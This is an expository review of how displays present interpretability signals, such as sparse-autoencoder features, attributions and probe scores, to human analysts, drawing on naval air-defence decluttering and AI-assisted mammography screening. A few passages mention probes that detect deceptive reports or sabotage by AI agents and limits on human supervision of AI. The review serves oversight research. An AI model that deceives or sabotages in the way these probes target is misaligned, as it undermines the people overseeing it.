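# Designing interfaces for reviewing interpretability signals and model diagnostics

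## What an analyst is shown and how a display can be judged

Interpretability research tries to work out what an AI model has learned and how it arrives at its outputs. Its tools produce signals, which are numbers that describe the model's internal state while it processes a text or an image. An analyst reads these signals to reach a judgement about the model, for example that one of its answers rests on a mistake. The analyst sees the signals through a display, such as a ranked list, a chart, a network diagram or a single warning light. The display determines which signals the analyst sees, in what order, and with how much explanation. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) argued that researchers had developed powerful methods for producing signals but left people with impoverished interfaces for reading them.

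### One sentence and the signals it yields

A language model computes how probable each possible next token is in a piece of text, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. Each token in the text enters the model as a long list of numbers. A stack of layers rewrites that list, and the model computes the probabilities from the last version. An activation is one of the numbers computed along the way, the value that a unit inside the model has for a given input.

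Suppose a model must continue the text 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels', where "sad" is a good continuation and "happy" is a poor one. An analyst who wanted to know how the model gets to "sad" could print out every activation but would learn very little, because the numbers aren't labelled with what they represent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that a single unit also tends to respond to several unrelated concepts. One common explanation, still a hypothesis, is that models hold more concepts than they have units, so each concept is a pattern across many units, and the patterns overlap. Geometrically, such a pattern is a direction. A feature is a direction or unit inside a model that tends to be active for one recognisable concept.

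To find features, researchers train a second, much smaller network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this for Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from the company Anthropic. Their SAE has two halves. The encoder takes the activations $x$ of one layer and computes a strength for every feature $i$ in a very large set:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

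Here $w_i$ and $b_i$ are numbers that the SAE learns, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the original activations by adding up the feature directions $d_i$, each in proportion to its strength, plus a constant $b$:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training reduces both the gap between $x$ and the rebuilt $\hat{x}$ and the total strength of the active features. The second penalty makes the autoencoder sparse by leaving nearly all features at exactly zero for any one token. Nobody specifies the concepts in advance. After training, a person or another model names a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active and guessing what they have in common.

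For John's sentence, *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports one feature for the need or desire to be alone, active from the word "alone" onwards, and another for sadness, active on "John feels". Both look like steps towards the answer, but sorting features by activation does not put both at the top. Several of the most active features respond to the marker that opens every text. Among the rest, the feature for the desire to be alone ranks first, followed by one for "be" in phrases like "want to be" and one for the word "alone" itself.

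Sorting the features by attribution puts those for the desire to be alone and for sadness in the top two places. An attribution is a score for how much an input or an internal feature contributed to an output. Here it is a linear estimate of how much the model's preference for "sad" over "happy" would shift if the feature were absent. Researchers can also set the feature to zero and run the model again, which they call ablation. Ablation is more trustworthy but much slower, because every feature at every token needs its own run. The two methods agreed fairly well across the paper's case studies, with a correlation of 0.8.

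For a probe score, by contrast, researchers choose the concept first. They then collect texts that do and do not show it, and fit a formula that tells the two groups apart by their activations. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses this version, among others, to detect sabotage. A sadness probe would give John's sentence one number per token. Longer texts require a way to summarize these numbers. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests probes for deceptive reports by AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. It scores every token of the agent's own text and uses the maximum as the score for the whole run. The analyst can then rank runs by a single number, but one odd token can determine that number, and longer runs have more chances of a high score.

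### Why a display has to leave things out

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token. John's sentence has around fifteen tokens, so even this short text could yield some 4,000 separate readings from a single layer. Reviewing every feature is impractical. In the largest SAE, 65% of the features were "dead", meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. At ten seconds each, one person working full time would need about sixteen years to look through the remaining features, which number nearly 12 million.

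So every display is selective, and the selection rule matters a great deal. *Scaling Monosemanticity* gives a harder example than John's, a prompt asking for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Reaching the answer, Sacramento, requires linking Bryant to his team, the Los Angeles Lakers, and the team to California. The paper found features for all of these, and ablation confirmed that they mattered. But the Lakers feature ranked only 70th by activation, and the California feature 97th. A list of the ten most active features would have included only three of the ten with the largest causal effect, while a list of the ten with the highest attribution would have included eight.

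That example strongly supports ranking features by attribution when the question is where an answer came from, though the paper calls it somewhat cherry-picked. For some other prompts, the same method found mainly features tied to the input or the output, with no interesting steps in between. The SAEs also accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, so up to 35% is missing from the features and from any display of them, however they are ranked.

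### Finding, explaining and checking

An analyst looking for problems has many conversations or agent runs to review, perhaps thousands, and a few seconds for each. A score for each item and a sensible order help more with this task than any detail about the model's internals. A bad display can make the analyst miss a problem or lose a day on harmless items.

An analyst explaining an output starts with one item that has already caught someone's attention and wants to see the few internal steps that led to it. The attribution ranking for Sacramento shows these steps. A single score or the full list of readings would be useless for this task.

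Deciding whether a claim about the model is true takes evidence that could count against it. Suppose the claim is that the model uses the California feature to get from the team to the state. One check is to change the question so that the state no longer matters. When the prompt asked instead for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Bryant and Lakers features still had the largest effects and the California feature had little effect, as expected if the claim is true. A list of top features for the first prompt could not have shown this. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) treats validation as a separate step, after researchers have divided a network into parts and described what each part does. Until a description is validated, it is a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues apply the same rule to probes. When a probe detects deceptive reasoning,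 establishing whether the detection was a false alarm takes a targeted intervention in the model.

### How to test a display

A display is good if it helps people do their task better. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, uses fewer and less severe harms as the standard. An experiment on a list of features is unlikely to measure that directly, so researchers use proxies that are easier to measure.

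The most important measure of a display is how accurate analysts are against ground truth, the correct answer established independently of the display. Ground truth is scarce in interpretability because often nobody knows why a model gave its answer. One way around this is to build a model with a known peculiarity and see whether analysts find it. Researchers also record time and mental effort, usually measuring effort with a questionnaire. Confidence is worth recording too, but only alongside accuracy, because a display that makes analysts more confident without making them more accurate is harmful.

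A display can change how long people take to reach a judgment without significantly changing their accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a theme was present among sixteen words in a series of puzzles. Some participants received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Others received only tools for exploring the evidence. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups, but participants with only the tools took an average of 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who received a recommendation.

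The display people like or trust most can be worse at helping them notice an AI's errors. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked participants to judge whether the fat content of a plate of food exceeded a given percentage, with advice from a simulated AI that was wrong on a quarter of the plates. Half the time the advice came with pictures of similar plates, and half the time with a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised. Participants noticed the AI's errors better with the pictures but preferred and trusted the ingredient list, so a survey would have picked the worse design. In a separate experiment, participants only had to predict what the AI would answer, a common shortcut in such research. There they preferred and trusted the pictures, so even their preferences did not carry over from the easy task to the real one.

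### Sensitivity, criterion and rare problems

A single accuracy percentage also doesn't distinguish an analyst who misses problems from one who raises as many false alarms. Signal detection theory, a framework for decisions under uncertainty, separates sensitivity, which is how well someone tells problems from non-problems, from the response criterion, which is how readily they report a problem. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) notes that the theory applies to people, medical tests and automated processes. A probe and the person reading it can therefore be scored on the same scale.

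Let $H$ be the hit rate, the share of real problems that the analyst reports, and $F$ the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless items that the analyst reports by mistake. Benk and Miller use the standard formulas

$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H) + Z(F)]$$

where $Z$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. A larger $d'$ means better discrimination. A positive $c$ means a conservative judge, who wants a lot of evidence before reporting a problem, and a negative $c$ a liberal one. Someone with 90% hits and 5% false alarms has a $d'$ of 2.93 and a $c$ of 0.18. Someone with 95% hits and 10% false alarms has the same $d'$, and a $c$ of −0.18. The second person is no better at the task, only quicker to report.

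How much this matters depends on the base rate, the share of reviewed items that really contain a problem. Suppose 10 items out of 10,000 are bad, and an automatic flag has the first pair of rates, 90% hits and 5% false alarms. It catches 9 of the 10 bad items and also marks about 500 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of the roughly 509 flags are right. With the second pair, 95% hits and 10% false alarms, the analyst receives about 1,009 flagged items, which include on average only half a bad item more. For even half of the flags to be right at 90% hits, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below one in a thousand. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a flag that never marked anything would be correct on 99.9% of items, compared with 95% for the first flag.

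No single criterion suits every case. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) calculates the best one from how common the signal is, how sensitive the detector is, and how harmful each kind of error is. The best criterion is stricter for rare problems and looser for catastrophic ones. These adjustments conflict in AI safety, where the problems of most concern are both rare and catastrophic.

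A display can unintentionally shift the criterion. In the word-puzzle experiment, sensitivity did not differ significantly between the interfaces, but participants who received a recommendation were more willing to say that a theme was present than those without AI help. The shift in $c$ was 0.19 for a recommendation alone and 0.34 for a recommendation with an explanation. Participants who explored the evidence without a recommendation showed no significant shift. Background knowledge improved sensitivity but did not affect the criterion. Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the shift in criterion. The participants were lay people solving puzzles, so the sizes of these effects may not transfer to analysts of AI models.

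### Attention, density and clutter

A person needs several days to review five hundred false alarms that a computer could process with little trouble. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, a 2026 paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list limited attention and throughput among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. They argue that the amount of AI behaviour to monitor is growing faster than the hours people can spend monitoring it. AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* adds a difficulty that more staff would not remove. Auditors may face a stream in which nearly everything is fine, and people find it hard to stay alert for rare failures.

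Information density is how much separate information a display shows at once. Clutter is the part of that information that makes the task at hand slower or less accurate, so it depends on the task and can't be measured by counting items on the screen. For example, features that respond to the start of every text are clutter to someone explaining why John feels sad, but an engineer checking whether the SAE works properly may need to see them. Decluttering means dimming, grouping, filtering or removing items so that the relevant ones are easier to find.

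Olah and colleagues faced this problem with an image classifier whose layers contain tens of thousands of readings for one picture. They proposed merging units that act together into a few groups, to reduce the display to what they called human scale. They point out that any grouping loses information, and that one can choose whether the groups preserve what the network detected, what would change its output, or what caused the output it gave. The groups apply to only one picture, so the analyst has to learn new ones for the next.

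## A naval air-defence display that dims low-threat aircraft

Dimming declutters a display less drastically than merging items into groups, because every item stays in place and the less important ones turn fainter. Researchers working with the US Navy tested dimming on a map of aircraft.

An air-defence team on a warship watches such a map for aircraft that might attack. Each aircraft appears as a symbol, and the operators must pick out the dangerous ones while listening to messages, keeping track of resources and preparing reports. False alarms and missed threats can both be catastrophic. Liebhaber and Feher (2002), in *Air Threat Assessment*, recall an example of each from the late 1980s. The crew of the USS Vincennes identified a harmless aircraft as a threat, and the crew of the USS Stark failed to identify a real one.

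In *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays*, St. John, Smallman and colleagues (2005) had 27 experienced Navy users defend a ship in a realistic simulation with a crowded airspace. An algorithm continuously rated each aircraft's threat and dimmed the symbols of the less threatening ones. For comparison, the users also worked with an ordinary display where every symbol was equally bright.

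### Scoring the threat

The automation relied on heuristics, or rules of thumb, which St. John and Smallman (2006) describe as relatively simple in *Getting Back Up to Speed*. Liebhaber and Feher had published a rule-based algorithm from the same research group a few years earlier. The dimmed display may have used different rules, but their algorithm shows how this kind of scoring works.

The researchers began by studying how Navy personnel judge the threat an aircraft poses. They identified 18 cues, of which people typically used 6 to 13. The most important were the aircraft's origin, its response to an electronic identification signal, intelligence reports, its altitude, how close it was to a recognised air route, and its radar signature. People first guessed the type of aircraft, for example an airliner or a military jet. Each type had a starting threat rating and a set of expected values,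 such as a range of altitudes. People then checked the cues against these expected values in a fairly fixed order, starting with the most important.

The algorithm follows the same steps. It raises or lowers the presumed type's starting rating for each cue. For an aircraft near a coast, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 to the rating and 500 knots adds 1.8. If the six main cues all have expected values, the algorithm stops. If any value is unexpected, it continues through the lesser cues until they offset the mismatch or run out.

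Liebhaber and Feher compared the algorithm's ratings with those of 17 experienced Navy personnel. The correlation was 0.71, which means the algorithm accounted for about half of the variation in the experts' ratings, and its ratings were within the range of variation among the experts. The reported p-value of .022 corresponds to a sample of about ten aircraft, so the estimate is rough. Rules like these are good enough to suggest where to look first, but an experienced officer will disagree with some of the ratings.

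The officers also preferred threat ratings of high, medium or low to numbers, because they considered threat a fuzzy concept and thought a number implied precision that wasn't there. A dimmed display is even coarser, since brightness alone shows only whether an aircraft is above or below a threshold.

That threshold is the software's response criterion. A high threshold leaves a cleaner map but makes the software more likely to dim an aircraft that matters. Feher's *GeoPlot Declutter Interface Usability Evaluation* describes an experiment, very probably this one, that compared medium and high thresholds and tested two decluttered interfaces against a standard one.

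### The effect on speed and judgement

Dimming improved the timeliness of responses to threatening aircraft by 25% compared with the ordinary display. The benefit was especially large for threats nearer the edge of the map. This may be because stress narrows people's attention towards the centre of their gaze, as older research on "tunnel vision" suggests, and a bright symbol near the edge is easier to notice when the symbols around it are faint.

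Users spot-checked the ratings, which St. John and colleagues considered appropriate for an algorithm of this kind. Dimming had very little effect on which aircraft users judged to be significant threats. In an earlier conference paper of the same title, St. John, Manes and colleagues (2004) reported that dimming increased the attention users paid to threats. So the ratings seem to have changed the order in which users looked at aircraft, but left them to judge the threats themselves.

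In the word puzzles, by contrast, AI recommendations shifted people's response criterion. The difference may be because the Navy users were experts who could form their own opinion of an aircraft, while the puzzle solvers were lay people. It may also be because a faint symbol is a weaker hint than an explicit answer. The experiment can't separate these explanations. With only 27 users, it could also have missed a small shift in judgement.

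As for preference, 25 of the 27 users liked the dimmed display better than the ordinary one.

### Dimming or removal

If the less threatening aircraft are a distraction, the software could remove them, and measures of search speed give little reason to keep them. In *Visual Search and Decluttering in Tactical Situation Displays* (2021), fifteen Air Force pilots searched cockpit displays that researchers had decluttered by dimming symbols, turning them into dots, shrinking them or removing them. With every technique, the pilots were faster and more accurate than with a cluttered display.

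Dimming is safer than removal when the algorithm gives a low rating to an aircraft that is about to attack. If the software removes the symbol, the operator cannot notice the aircraft until its rating changes. A dimmed symbol is harder to spot, but the operator can still see the aircraft turn towards the ship, so the delay may be short. Dimming also keeps low-rated aircraft on the screen for spot-checks, which partly explains the Navy users' habit of checking.

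Keeping the faint symbols also lets operators answer questions that involve both the important items and the background, such as whether a suspicious aircraft is flying close to an airliner. *The role of highlighting in visual search through maps* (Martens, Wickens and colleagues, 2004) describes two experiments on dispatching vehicles. The researchers varied the brightness of either the vehicles or the destinations on a cluttered map, and asked some questions about one class of item and others that required both. They concluded that decluttering was possible under these conditions. Removing the destinations would have made the questions that required both unanswerable.

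Dimmed symbols still take up space and can overlap bright ones, so a map with thousands of them would remain crowded. The simulated airspaces in this line of research had far fewer aircraft, and a later experiment by the same group had about 50 on screen at any time.

### Changes that nobody notices

Brightness shows which aircraft the software currently rates as threatening. An operator also needs to know what has changed, for example that an aircraft has left its air route or suddenly descended. People are much worse at noticing such changes than they expect. Psychologists define change blindness as the failure to notice a change when something interrupts the view or draws attention elsewhere. In a well-known demonstration, an experimenter asked pedestrians for directions. During each conversation, two men carrying a door walked between them, and a different person took the experimenter's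 place behind it. Most of the pedestrians didn't notice.

Air-defence displays are prone to the same failure because they usually show only the current situation. Someone who looks away for a minute returns to a map on which the symbols have moved. To find out what happened, they have to remember the old map, match its symbols to those on the new one and compare the two maps.

Smallman and St. John review two experiments on this problem in *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool*. In the first, undergraduates watched either 13 or 40 aircraft and reported the most threatening changes, both during normal monitoring and after a minute of mental arithmetic. With a display comparable to the Navy's, they correctly identified 34% of the critical changes. Their confidence in their ability to do the task fell by 26% after they tried it.

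The researchers' remedy was a table beside the map, called CHEX (Change History Explicit). Software adds a row for each significant change it detects, with the time, the aircraft's number and a short description of the change. Selecting a row highlights that aircraft on the map, and the user can sort the table by time, aircraft or type of change. On the crowded map, people using CHEX identified changes 80% faster than those using the ordinary display.

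Two simpler designs did less well than CHEX. One was a plain table with no links to the map, so users had to search for each aircraft themselves. The other added a red circle around every changed aircraft. The circles did not improve on the plain table, and on the crowded map CHEX was 40% faster. Attention cues like these can add clutter without adding much information. Because all the circles look alike, a user who returns to a map full of them can tell that many things have changed, but not what changed or where to begin.

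The second experiment shows more precisely why the list works. *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes, 2005) randomly assigned 35 members of the public to one of five displays. Each person monitored three 15-minute scenarios with an average of 36 significant changes. The screen went blank five times per scenario, for either 30 seconds or two minutes, while the aircraft kept moving. To report a change, participants had to select the right aircraft and then say which of its attributes had changed.

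People with the ordinary display missed 30% of the changes that happened while they were watching and as many as 48% of those that happened during interruptions. People with CHEX missed none and responded 57% faster.

A third group saw small red triangles on the aircraft that had changed, and each triangle stayed until the participant reported the change. This group missed few changes but made more errors than any other group. The triangles helped participants detect a change but didn't show what it was, such as whether the aircraft had sped up or descended, so participants often guessed.

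The two remaining groups could replay the missed period at twenty times normal speed. One of these groups also saw triangles marking the changes, but only while the replay ran. This group missed more changes than the people whose triangles stayed on the map. That is some evidence against hiding useful information behind a button, even one that people press often.

The last group had the replay without any marks. They detected about 60% of changes, the same as people with no tool, and in one analysis they were slower than every other group. Watching a replay takes time, and spotting changes in it is no easier than spotting them live. Yet these participants used it about 30 times in every scenario, and their use didn't decline as the experiment went on.

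These results strongly support showing changes explicitly, but they are weaker evidence about how large the benefit would be in practice. The software listed every change that counted under rules fixed in advance, such as crossing a ring 50 miles from the ship. A list with gaps would presumably help less, and it might make people stop looking for the changes it leaves out. Each group also had only about seven people, and the team that ran the tests had designed CHEX.

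A separate list is not always the best place for new information. St. John and Smallman describe a trade-off between easy access and clutter. A list keeps the map clean, but the user has to look away from the map and select a row to see the details in place. In a different task, where users supervised a mission through messages from team members, they did better when new messages appeared on the map immediately and only older ones were hidden. The researchers suggest that the extra clutter may be worthwhile just after an interruption, when the user's main job is catching up, but not during normal monitoring, when the user also has other tasks to attend to.

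### Why people prefer the wrong display

The replay is appealing because it shows events as they really happened. Smallman and St. John (2005), in *Naive Realism*, argue that this appeal is an example of naive realism, which they define as misplaced faith in people's ability to get information out of realistic displays. They trace it to the mistaken beliefs that vision is effortless, accurate and complete. If these beliefs were true, a designer would only have to reproduce the scene and the viewer would take in everything important.

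The other main example compares miniature three-dimensional aircraft and ships with the abstract symbols the military normally uses. Navy users liked the realistic icons and expected to perform better with them, but the abstract symbols consistently led to better identification in tests of naming, memory and visual search. One reason is that real aircraft look alike, so realistic icons of them do too, while designers can make symbols as different from each other as they like. Another is that perspective makes different kinds of information hard to tell apart. From some angles, an aircraft descending towards the east looks much like one flying level towards the southeast.

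Three-dimensional views also distort distance. In a perspective drawing, depth shrinks faster than width as things get further away, but people tend to read both as shrinking at the same rate, so they underestimate distances, especially at the back of the scene. The researchers found this error in 71% of line drawings by a large sample of psychology students. The error is small within arm's reach, so it rarely causes trouble in daily life and people have little chance to discover it.

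Nearly everyone preferred the dimmed display, even though it is less realistic than the ordinary one, since a low-threat aircraft isn't fainter in the sky. This suggests that people's preferences are not reliably wrong, although they can't replace a test of performance. Smallman and St. John also acknowledge a more sensible reason for wanting realism, which is that users may worry that a designer will remove something they need. Dimming a symbol gives them less reason to worry than removing it.

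The paper doesn't recommend plain or unattractive displays. It suggests caricaturing reality, keeping the features that matter for the task and dropping the rest. Its hybrids of military symbols and simplified outlines of the real objects reportedly did extremely well on both performance and preference. A second suggestion is to supplement what people are likely to miss, as CHEX does. The third is to warn people about the errors they are likely to make, ideally indicating how large the error is. The paper notes that the warning on a car's side mirror, that objects are closer than they appear, gives no such indication.

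### What the air-defence task provided

Dimming low-threat aircraft requires a usable definition of threat. Experienced personnel relied on overlapping sets of cues and gave some much more weight than others, so researchers could write rules that came close to expert judgement. The rules could be wrong about some aircraft, as long as they were right often enough to make looking at the bright symbols first a good strategy.

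The users could tell when the rules were wrong because they knew what an airliner's speed and altitude should be and could judge an aircraft without knowing its rating. A novice who had learned what a threat looks like from the display itself would have had no independent way to spot-check the ratings.

The map also gave users evidence that did not depend on the algorithm. An aircraft's position relative to the ship and the air routes stayed visible at any brightness. Aircraft also moved slowly and continuously, so a user could keep track of a faint one. Activations and attributions have no natural map like this, which is one reason to be careful about applying the result to them.

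Finally, most aircraft on the screen were not threats, and there were few enough aircraft to fit on one map. If most had exceeded the threshold, dimming the rest would have achieved little. With thousands of harmless aircraft, a few spot-checks would have covered only a tiny share, and a wrongly dimmed aircraft would have been much easier to miss.

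## AI marks and risk scores in breast-cancer screening

Users of the naval display had few enough aircraft to spot-check the faint ones. Radiologists who screen women for breast cancer review far more cases, nearly all of them normal. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of Germany's programme, describes the job as repetitively reading hundreds of images a week. For each case, the radiologist examines a mammogram, a set of X-ray images of both breasts, and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Many European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists judge every mammogram, to miss fewer cancers.

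Breast-cancer screening is the best-measured case of experts looking for rare problems while viewing a model's signals, because the results can be checked. Biopsies later show which of the recalled women had cancer, and some of the cancers that radiologists missed are found over the following years.

Those signals take two forms. Software can draw marks on the image, such as boxes around suspicious areas, to direct the radiologist's attention within a case. Radiologists call this computer-aided detection (CAD). Software can also give the whole mammogram a risk score, which the programme can use to decide how much human reading each case gets (triage).

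### Rare cancers are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes a laboratory search task in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. This seems to happen because people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and want more evidence before they report a target.

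Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested whether the effect occurs in a working clinic. Over nine months, they inserted 50 mammograms with a cancer and 50 without into the normal workflow of a US hospital, under fictitious names. Each mammogram went to one of fourteen radiologists. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an inserted case. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the same radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half of the cases had cancer.

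The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, all six laboratory readers found the same seven, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so all 15 were visible to someone looking for them. False alarms were less common in the clinic (20% against 27%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

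With these rates, the formulas for $d'$ and $c$ give a criterion of 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, so the radiologists wanted more evidence when cancer was rare. The clinic also had a lower $d'$, 1.37 against 1.79, which would fit a less thorough search. These figures are rough because the calculation pools several readers.

The comparison is imperfect because the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study. Evans and colleagues would have expected people to try harder with apparently real patients, which should have reduced misses in the clinic. But a needless recall in the laboratory harms nobody, which alone could make radiologists more willing to report a cancer. Under either explanation, if half of the cases in a display test contain a problem, the test will probably overstate how many problems people catch in routine use.

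### Early marks and the cancers they left out

CAD was widely used in the United States well before today's AI models, at an estimated cost of more than $400 million a year. Large US studies then found that it improved cancer detection little or not at all. Kunar gives several reasons. Developers usually tested the software on sets with many cancers, and people search differently when cancers are common. There was also little research on how to show the marks. Finally, when fewer than 1% of women have cancer, most marks fall on harmless tissue, the same base-rate problem that affects automatic flags.

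Another reason is that marks can make people worse at finding what the software has not marked. In earlier laboratory experiments, Kunar and her colleagues found that correct marks improved detection compared with no marks, but misses rose sharply when a mark was missing or in the wrong place. They attributed the extra misses to over-reliance, with people depending on the marks instead of their own judgement.

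The 2022 experiments tested whether showing the marks differently would help. Kunar taught students to recognise a cancerous mass and then showed them 1,000 mammograms in each condition, 100 of which contained one. Of these 100, 60 had a red box around the cancer, 20 had a box in the wrong place, and 20 had no box. A quarter of the normal mammograms also had a box, so only 60 of the 305 boxes were correct.

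Students missed 29% of the cancers when the boxes were on screen from the start and 21% when the boxes appeared only after the student had given a first answer, with no significant difference in false alarms. The improvement came from cancers in images where the box was in the wrong place, because students who had already searched the image were less easily led away from the cancer. The delay made no significant difference for cancers without a box. For correctly boxed cancers, it raised misses from 6% to 11%, perhaps because some students stuck to their first answer.

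In another version, students saw the boxes only if they asked for them after giving a first answer, which they did on 34% of trials. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the boxes appeared automatically, although their false alarms fell from 30% to 17%. This is a problem for progressive disclosure, which shows a summary first and the detail only on request. Students could not tell which cases they needed help with, and they asked for the boxes about as often on normal mammograms as on those with cancer.

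Apart from any effect on trust, boxes cover part of the breast tissue and may disturb the overall impression that helps readers detect cancer, as Patterson and Kunar (2024) point out in *The message matters*.

Experience seems to give only partial protection against wrong AI suggestions, although students who spend about a second on each image are still poor stand-ins for radiologists. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review written for ultrasound staff, describes an experiment in which software suggested a suspicion rating for each mammogram, and some ratings were deliberately wrong. Readers were right about 80% of the time when the suggested rating was correct. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% among inexperienced readers and 46% among very experienced ones. A wrong overall rating sways readers more than a misplaced box does, so wrong marks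 may cause a smaller drop.

### The Swedish trial

Newer software has done much better in practice. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results of a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Half were randomly assigned to standard double reading and half to a procedure in which AI software scored each mammogram. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that one radiologist read the mammograms with a low or intermediate score, and two read those with a high score. The software also provided marks to support the radiologists while they read.

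Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading. Doctors call this hit rate "sensitivity", which is different from $d'$. The false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups, so recalling more healthy women does not explain the higher hit rate with AI. The whole procedure, including the radiologists and any software, has a $d'$ of about 3.03 with AI and 2.81 without.

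The gain came with a lower reading workload. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, compares the trial's successive analyses. AI support cut the workload by 44% in the interim results, which covered the first 80,000 women, and by almost exactly the same amount in the full trial. If workload means the number of readings, only about one mammogram in nine went to a second reader.

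The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. The rate was 12% lower with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women) than without it (1.76). The confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial doesn't establish a reduction, but it narrowly rules out a 20% increase, the limit that the researchers had set in advance.

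According to Sánchez, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without. AI support led to 1.4 more cancers found at screening but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have surfaced within two years. Some may have been dangerous cancers caught early, and others may have been slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of harmless cancers) or deaths from breast cancer, so its results cannot show how many were of each kind.

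### Marks, triage or both

Women in the AI group had both marks and triage, so the trial measured only their combined effect. Marks may have led radiologists to cancers they would otherwise have overlooked. Triage may also have improved detection, since a radiologist who knows that a mammogram has a high score has reason to look longer and to accept weaker evidence. One component may even have done some harm that the other made up for. To separate the effects, researchers would need four groups: marks alone, triage alone, both, and neither.

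AI-STREAM, a Korean study, tested AI detection support in a programme where only one radiologist reads each mammogram, so risk scores could not be used to assign second readings. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists there found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with the support and 5.01 without it, with no significant change in recalls. This suggests that marks can improve detection without triage, although the study was not a randomised trial.

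*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, pooled studies of triage and found almost no change in detection (a ratio of 1.02) and 11% fewer recalls. For marks shown during a single reading, the detection ratio was 1.31, but this estimate comes from only two US studies and has a confidence interval of 0.90 to 1.91. The triage figure is weak evidence that marks find the extra cancers while triage saves work, because each triage study set its threshold to maintain the programme's past hit rate. A different threshold could have produced a different result.

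A risk score can also be useful without being shown to radiologists as they read. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI results. Any mammogram above a set risk score then went to a joint discussion, even if no radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this arrangement was superior to conventional reading. Radiologists can't over-rely on AI marks in their first judgement because they don't see any, but the arrangement doesn't reduce the amount of reading they do.

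### What triage does to the remaining cases

Triage directs attention much like the dimmed naval display, because software ranks the items and people spend less effort on the lowest-ranked ones. It also changes how rare problems are in each group, which affects how likely people are to miss them.

Suppose 7 women in 1,000 have cancer, and 5 of them are among the 100 with the highest scores. In this high-risk group the base rate is 5%, about seven times the average, so the low-prevalence effect should be weaker. The other 900 mammograms contain 2 cancers, a base rate of about 0.2%. Only one radiologist reads each of these, and has good reason to expect no cancer. The software gave both cancers low scores, so it may well have left them unmarked, and triage puts them in the group where people are least likely to correct its mistakes.

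The exchange seems to have been worthwhile in Sweden, since overall detection rose and interval cancers did not increase significantly. A less accurate score would put more cancers in the low-risk group, and the result could be worse. A team that uses a probe to choose which AI conversations people read takes the same risk, usually with nothing like interval cancers to show later what it missed.

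Evans and colleagues suggest monitoring readers by routinely adding known cancers to the normal workflow. If a programme added some to the low-risk group, it could measure how many cancers readers miss there. This would also make cancer slightly less rare, although an increase from 0.3% to 1% is probably too small to change how people search. They also mention a remedy that has worked in the laboratory, which is to show people a short burst of images with many targets just before the real search.

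### More explanation beside the advice

Explaining the software's advice might help prevent over-reliance. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) asked 28 US clinicians, most of them radiologists, to classify ultrasound images of breast tissue as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians judged ten images alone and then ten more at each of four levels of AI support. The first level gave the AI's classification, and the second added a probability for each of the three classes. The third also showed the location of the suspected tumour, and the fourth distinguished areas of high and low confidence within that location. The AI was 81% accurate.

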